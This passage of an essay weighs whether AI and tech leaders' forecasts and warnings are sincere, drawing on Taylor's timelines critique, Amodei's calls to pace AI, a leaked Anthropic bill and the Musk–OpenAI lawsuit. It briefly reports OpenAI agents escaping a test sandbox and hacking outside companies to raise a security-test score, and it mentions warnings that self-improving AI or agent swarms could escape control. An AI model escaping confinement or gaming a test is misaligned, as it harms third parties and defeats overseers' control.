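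The defence weakens if the funded company's chance is only 35 per cent and the founder still says 60. Her promise has still raised the chance considerably, from 5 per cent to 35. But suppose investors put $1 million into each of 100 such companies and get $2 million back from each success. They receive $70 million and lose $30 million. The 30 extra working batteries may be worth $30 million, but the investors are paying for them, and they agreed to a bet with a 60 per cent chance of success.

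Habitual exaggeration also harms honest optimists. Once investors learn that founders tend to claim twice their real chance of success, they will halve the estimates they hear. They will then treat a founder who truthfully says 60 per cent as if she had a 30 per cent chance, and she won't get the funding her forecast depended on.

Belief can change only what hasn't happened yet. More money might have produced a better Edison, but it could not have made it true that Pfizer had already approved a report. Delay matters too, because someone who bought the self-driving option in 2016 and sold the car eight years later got no benefit from any driverless Tesla that came afterwards.

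### Honest ways to promise

A founder can make confident promises without misleading people if she also tells them some things that she already knows:

- what the product does today, with the date and the size of the test
- who or what did the work in a demonstration, including any people out of sight
- what she forecast before, and what happened
- what the forecast depends on, such as money she hasn't raised
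- how long the company's cash will last
- which outsiders have checked the claims, in words that those outsiders have approved

For the battery company, this takes a few sentences: "Our longest lifetime test has run for eight months. If we raise $20 million, we think there is a 60 per cent chance that our battery will last ten years. Our last two target dates each slipped by a year, and we have cash for five months." Investors could still decide to share her optimism, but they would know how much of it rests on tests and could compare her next target date with the last two.

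Musk said "I think" and "probably", which let his listeners know that he might be wrong but not how often he had been wrong.

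## Are claims about the power and dangers of AI sincere, and would that settle the dispute?

Like Tesla, AI companies promise investors and customers a great deal, but unlike Tesla, they also warn that their product could cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect that both the promises and the warnings are hype, and that the companies' professed aim of benefiting humanity is a cover for making money. Each suspicion mixes up whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker's stated aim is the real one. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

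### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In AI circles, a "timeline" is a forecast of when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people in the field had strong reasons to predict that AGI would come soon, whether or not it would.

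One reason was money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain by 2019, and his Human Brain Project won €1.3 billion from the European Union. Another was fear of rivals. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and alarmed American companies formed a research group in response. When the programme fizzled out in 1992, some American computer scientists told The New York Times privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get money from the government.

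Taylor also thought that the field punished sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research in 1965, recalled that his MIT colleagues in the field "dared not be seen having lunch with me". When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out weaknesses in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, the researcher Yann LeCun answered that he and others were trying to do something about them instead of criticising people. Taylor objected that if critics must offer their own plan for building AGI, the public will hear mostly from people who expect it soon.

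She thought most forecasters were hiding their motives from themselves, not consciously lying. She still wrote that "people are being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam", and his essay *Against Lie Inflation* grew out of this exchange. His stronger objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about a bias towards distant forecasts. Other readers gave reasons to suspect such a bias. Researchers who remembered earlier booms and busts in AI funding feared that talk of AGI would damage their credibility. One reader listed four famous researchers, including LeCun, who had said publicly that AGI was a long way off. Another pointed out that a self-interested researcher would do best to say that AGI is remote but narrower AI will be hugely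 useful, since this attracts money without raising awkward questions. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally persuasive essay on the other side. But she hadn't tried to measure the opposing pressures, so her examples make a bias towards early forecasts plausible without showing that it was larger than the opposite bias.

### Seven years later

AI has since advanced much faster than most sceptics expected. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's own systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well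 as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model had scored 41.3 per cent.

One reader who went back to Taylor's essay wrote that the people she had thought deluded now looked very accurate. Another, who had shared her doubts, said that AI's boosters had been right about the direction of events, whatever their incentives. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls how unusual the boosters' view once was. A 2016 article took 8,500 words to argue that there was just over a 10 per cent chance of somebody building advanced AI by 2036. The executives' forecast now looks far less foolish than it did, though it is still open, since their ten years run until 2029 and the best agents fail more than half of the freelance projects.

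Taylor had said she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. They had more merit than she allowed, but this doesn't settle her claim about motives, because we can't tell why someone made a forecast from the fact that it came true.

Suppose that 100 careful forecasters and 100 promoters gave their views in 2019, and that the promoters would have said "soon" whatever they knew. Suppose also that 80 of the careful forecasters said "soon" if powerful AI really was coming soon, and 20 said it by mistake if it wasn't. These numbers are invented. If a person said "soon" and was right, she is one of 180 people, 100 of them promoters, so there is a 56 per cent chance that she was a promoter. If she was wrong, the chance is 100 in 120, or 83 per cent. Being right counts in her favour but doesn't rule out that she was a promoter.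 It would help more to learn that she had once made a forecast that hurt her own funding.

### Warnings from the people who build it

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could outrun people's ability to control it. His second was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall.

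David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called this plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), which means that an industry gets the government to regulate it in the industry's own interest. Large companies can afford the cost of following rules more easily than new ones. Sacks had already said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt (ChinaTechNews 2026, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*). In September, he asked why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

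Other critics share the suspicion. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had not signed a letter praising open-weight models shortly before it backed calls to control the pace of AI, although the company said it had never advocated banning them.

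Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public (an IPO) and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". On this view, Amodei can be entirely sincere and still be the wrong person to design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly argues from the left that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

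The best evidence on the other side comes from employees. On 28 July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and weren't asking for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers a day later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The signers included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's.

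Anthropic's employees had little to lose by signing, since their chief executive had signed too. But 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous in a copy of the list from the first evening (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They got no credit for signing, which suggests that they meant it. Some of the signers' comments would also make poor advertising. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder.

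The signers also have an answer to Sacks's question, which is that a company that slows down alone is at a disadvantage. Suppose five companies each add 4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe if they race and 1 point if they go slowly. The risk is 20 per cent if all of them race and 5 per cent if none does. If only one slows down, the risk is still 17 per cent, and that company may lose its customers to the other four. So a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe could keep racing and still ask for a law to slow them all down. Sacks's question still has some force, though, because anyone who believed these numbers might think it was worth losing a lot of customers to reduce the risk by 3 points.

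Some outsiders think the warnings are too mild. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) argues that Anthropic was right to warn people but understated the risks. Nate Soares called the employees' statement "still softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

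Much of this evidence fits both theories, because a frightened company and a cynical one would both ask for rules. Some readers therefore judge sincerity by a writer's manner. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position because she sees a genuine sense of obligation in his writing. She may well be right, but the experiments on detecting lies suggest that people are bad at judging sincerity.

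Proof that Amodei meant every word would not settle most of the dispute, because officials would still have to decide how large the danger is and whether his law would reduce it. Well-meant warnings can also do harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by announcing that AGI was near, although he thinks most of them had good intentions.

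### A confidential bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence of the company's aims than another essay would be, because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. The Next Web described the draft that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Subject | What Amodei had said in public | The leaked draft |
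|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The government should be able to block it | The government could block it only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Outside evaluators | Governments should require companies to give them access like an employee's | Evaluators would need no licence |
| State laws | He opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025 | The law would override some state laws |

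Amodei's position on blocking models dates from June, when he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmaking moves far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The condition of showing a court that a catastrophe is imminent is very hard to meet, particularly for a danger that Amodei himself expects to develop faster than governments can react. Overriding state laws would also spare AI companies some rules they already face. Someone who had read only the essays would probably have expected a tougher bill.

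Anthropic answered that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The rest of the draft can reasonably be defended. It gives the government some power to block a model, and a company that wants any law has to propose one that Congress might pass. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes Washington as in no hurry to act on the executives' warnings, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI. Anthropic may have wanted a stronger law but asked for one it thought could pass.

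In November Amodei published a stronger outline, which included a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He would have written the same outline if he had meant his earlier essays or if the leak had embarrassed him. To tell which, an outsider would need the drafts Anthropic has since shown to Congress and a record of what its lobbyists say about the stronger bill.

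The leak counts against the version of Sacks's charge in which Anthropic wants rules that keep out new competitors. A company with that aim would ask for demanding rules that only rich companies could follow, but safety advocates complained that the rules in the leaked draft were too weak. Amodei has also supported laws that apply only to large companies. Lawfare mentions a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, meant to spare small firms, though start-ups say it doesn't free them from the extra work. The draft fits better with a different suspicion, that Anthropic wants rules that don't cost it too much.

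### What OpenAI was for

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced that they would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave about $38 million. He left the board in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Musk started a rival, xAI, in 2023. The next year he sued, saying that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had used a charitable purpose to get his money and then turned the charity into a business.

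A fraud claim would have tested the founders' sincerity most directly, because Musk would have had to prove what they believed when they took his money. He brought one but dropped it shortly before the trial began in April 2026. His two main remaining claims were breach of charitable trust (using gifts for something other than their charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). In May, the jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), finding that Musk had sued too late. That finding depended on when he had known enough to go to court, so the jury did not decide whether the founders had meant what they said in 2015.

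The lawsuit did bring out relevant private documents. In January 2016, a few weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Anyone who joined OpenAI because they thought openness was one of its principles was wrong about the founders' reasons. But Musk was not deceived about this, because he had read the email and agreed.

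Musk's lawyers relied more on Brockman's private notes from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to set up a company. Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed to the non-profit and became a business three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that the lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it. The notes show that Brockman saw the danger of misleading Musk, but not that anyone had planned the change in 2015. By the standard of *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, the founders only had to hold their stated aim at the time they stated it.

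OpenAI's founders could also have wanted both to benefit humanity and to run the company that did it. In 2017 they decided that they needed billions of dollars, and the two aims conflicted when they had to settle who would control the money. Musk faced the same conflict, and he has since become a competitor who would have gained from winning his lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Tests for an outsider

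Even without knowing what the speakers believe, people can check some of what they say and do. The table compares the three kinds of claim on four such checks.

| Test | Forecasts of powerful AI | Warnings of danger | OpenAI's founding aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts that can be scored | Some | Few; most only say what AI could do | None |
| Private documents that match public statements | Hardly any are public | A draft bill matches in part | Emails and notes conflict in part |
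| Acts against the speaker's interest | Few | Some, though they also bring benefits | Altman took no shares |
| Disclosed stakes | Known in outline | Known in outline | Known in outline |

In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei made a forecast that outsiders can check. He said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Fifteen months later, the figure was a little over 80 per cent at Anthropic, which uses AI for coding more than almost any other company. He was wrong about the dates, but someone who had expected little to change would have been much further off. He also missed by far less than Musk did in his forecasts about self-driving cars.

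Warnings are harder to score. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If nothing happens by September 2027, he can still say that a swarm could have done it. In January 2026 he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". That is honest, but it means that no event could show the essay to be wrong. He could make his warnings easier to check by naming a test, a date, and the probability that AI agents will pass the test by then.

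Outsiders know little about what AI companies forecast in private. Amodei's proposal for evaluators with access like an employee's could help, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. But they check safety practices, and nobody has asked them to compare executives' private expectations with the executives' essays. The registration statement for Anthropic's sale of shares would be a better document to compare with the essays, since section 11, the rule in the *Omnicare* case, would apply to it. If Anthropic's lawyers describe the dangers of AI there as gravely as Amodei does, that will be good evidence that the company takes them seriously.

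A company's spending is also evidence of what it expects. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power if he thought AI would soon match a country full of geniuses. Amodei answered that a company that bought enough computing power for its fastest forecast would go bankrupt if growth came a year late. The reply is sensible, but it shows that he is less sure of the date than his boldest statements suggest.

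AI companies have sometimes acted against their interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents' attacks, though a company whose agents hack other firms might pause only because it fears lawsuits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (2026) reports that the U.S. military designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, but weaker evidence that it believes AI might escape human control, which is a different worry.

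Amodei's theory makes such acts harder to interpret. He says that responsible behaviour attracts talented staff, and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy it. He tells new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. If he is right, an act that looks like a sacrifice may bring enough benefits to make up for it, so it is weaker evidence of his motives than it would be if nobody rewarded caution. Delaying the sale of shares, as Karpf suggested, would have been a clearer sacrifice.

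The financial stakes are large and publicly known. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Amodei has written that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but they would still be very rich. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, so he could not have been building it mainly to make his own shares valuable, though he could have been seeking power or fame. The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Musk owns a competitor, and one of Taylor's readers pointed out that charities and universities gain when people believe a new technology is dangerous and needs expert guidance.

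Knowing that someone has a stake in an issue doesn't always tell us which side it gives them reason to take. A slowdown might make an Anthropic employee's shares less valuable by delaying new products, or more valuable by stopping rivals from catching up. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect would be larger. Without one, Sacks can say that the employees signed to protect their fortunes, while they can say that signing put their fortunes at risk.
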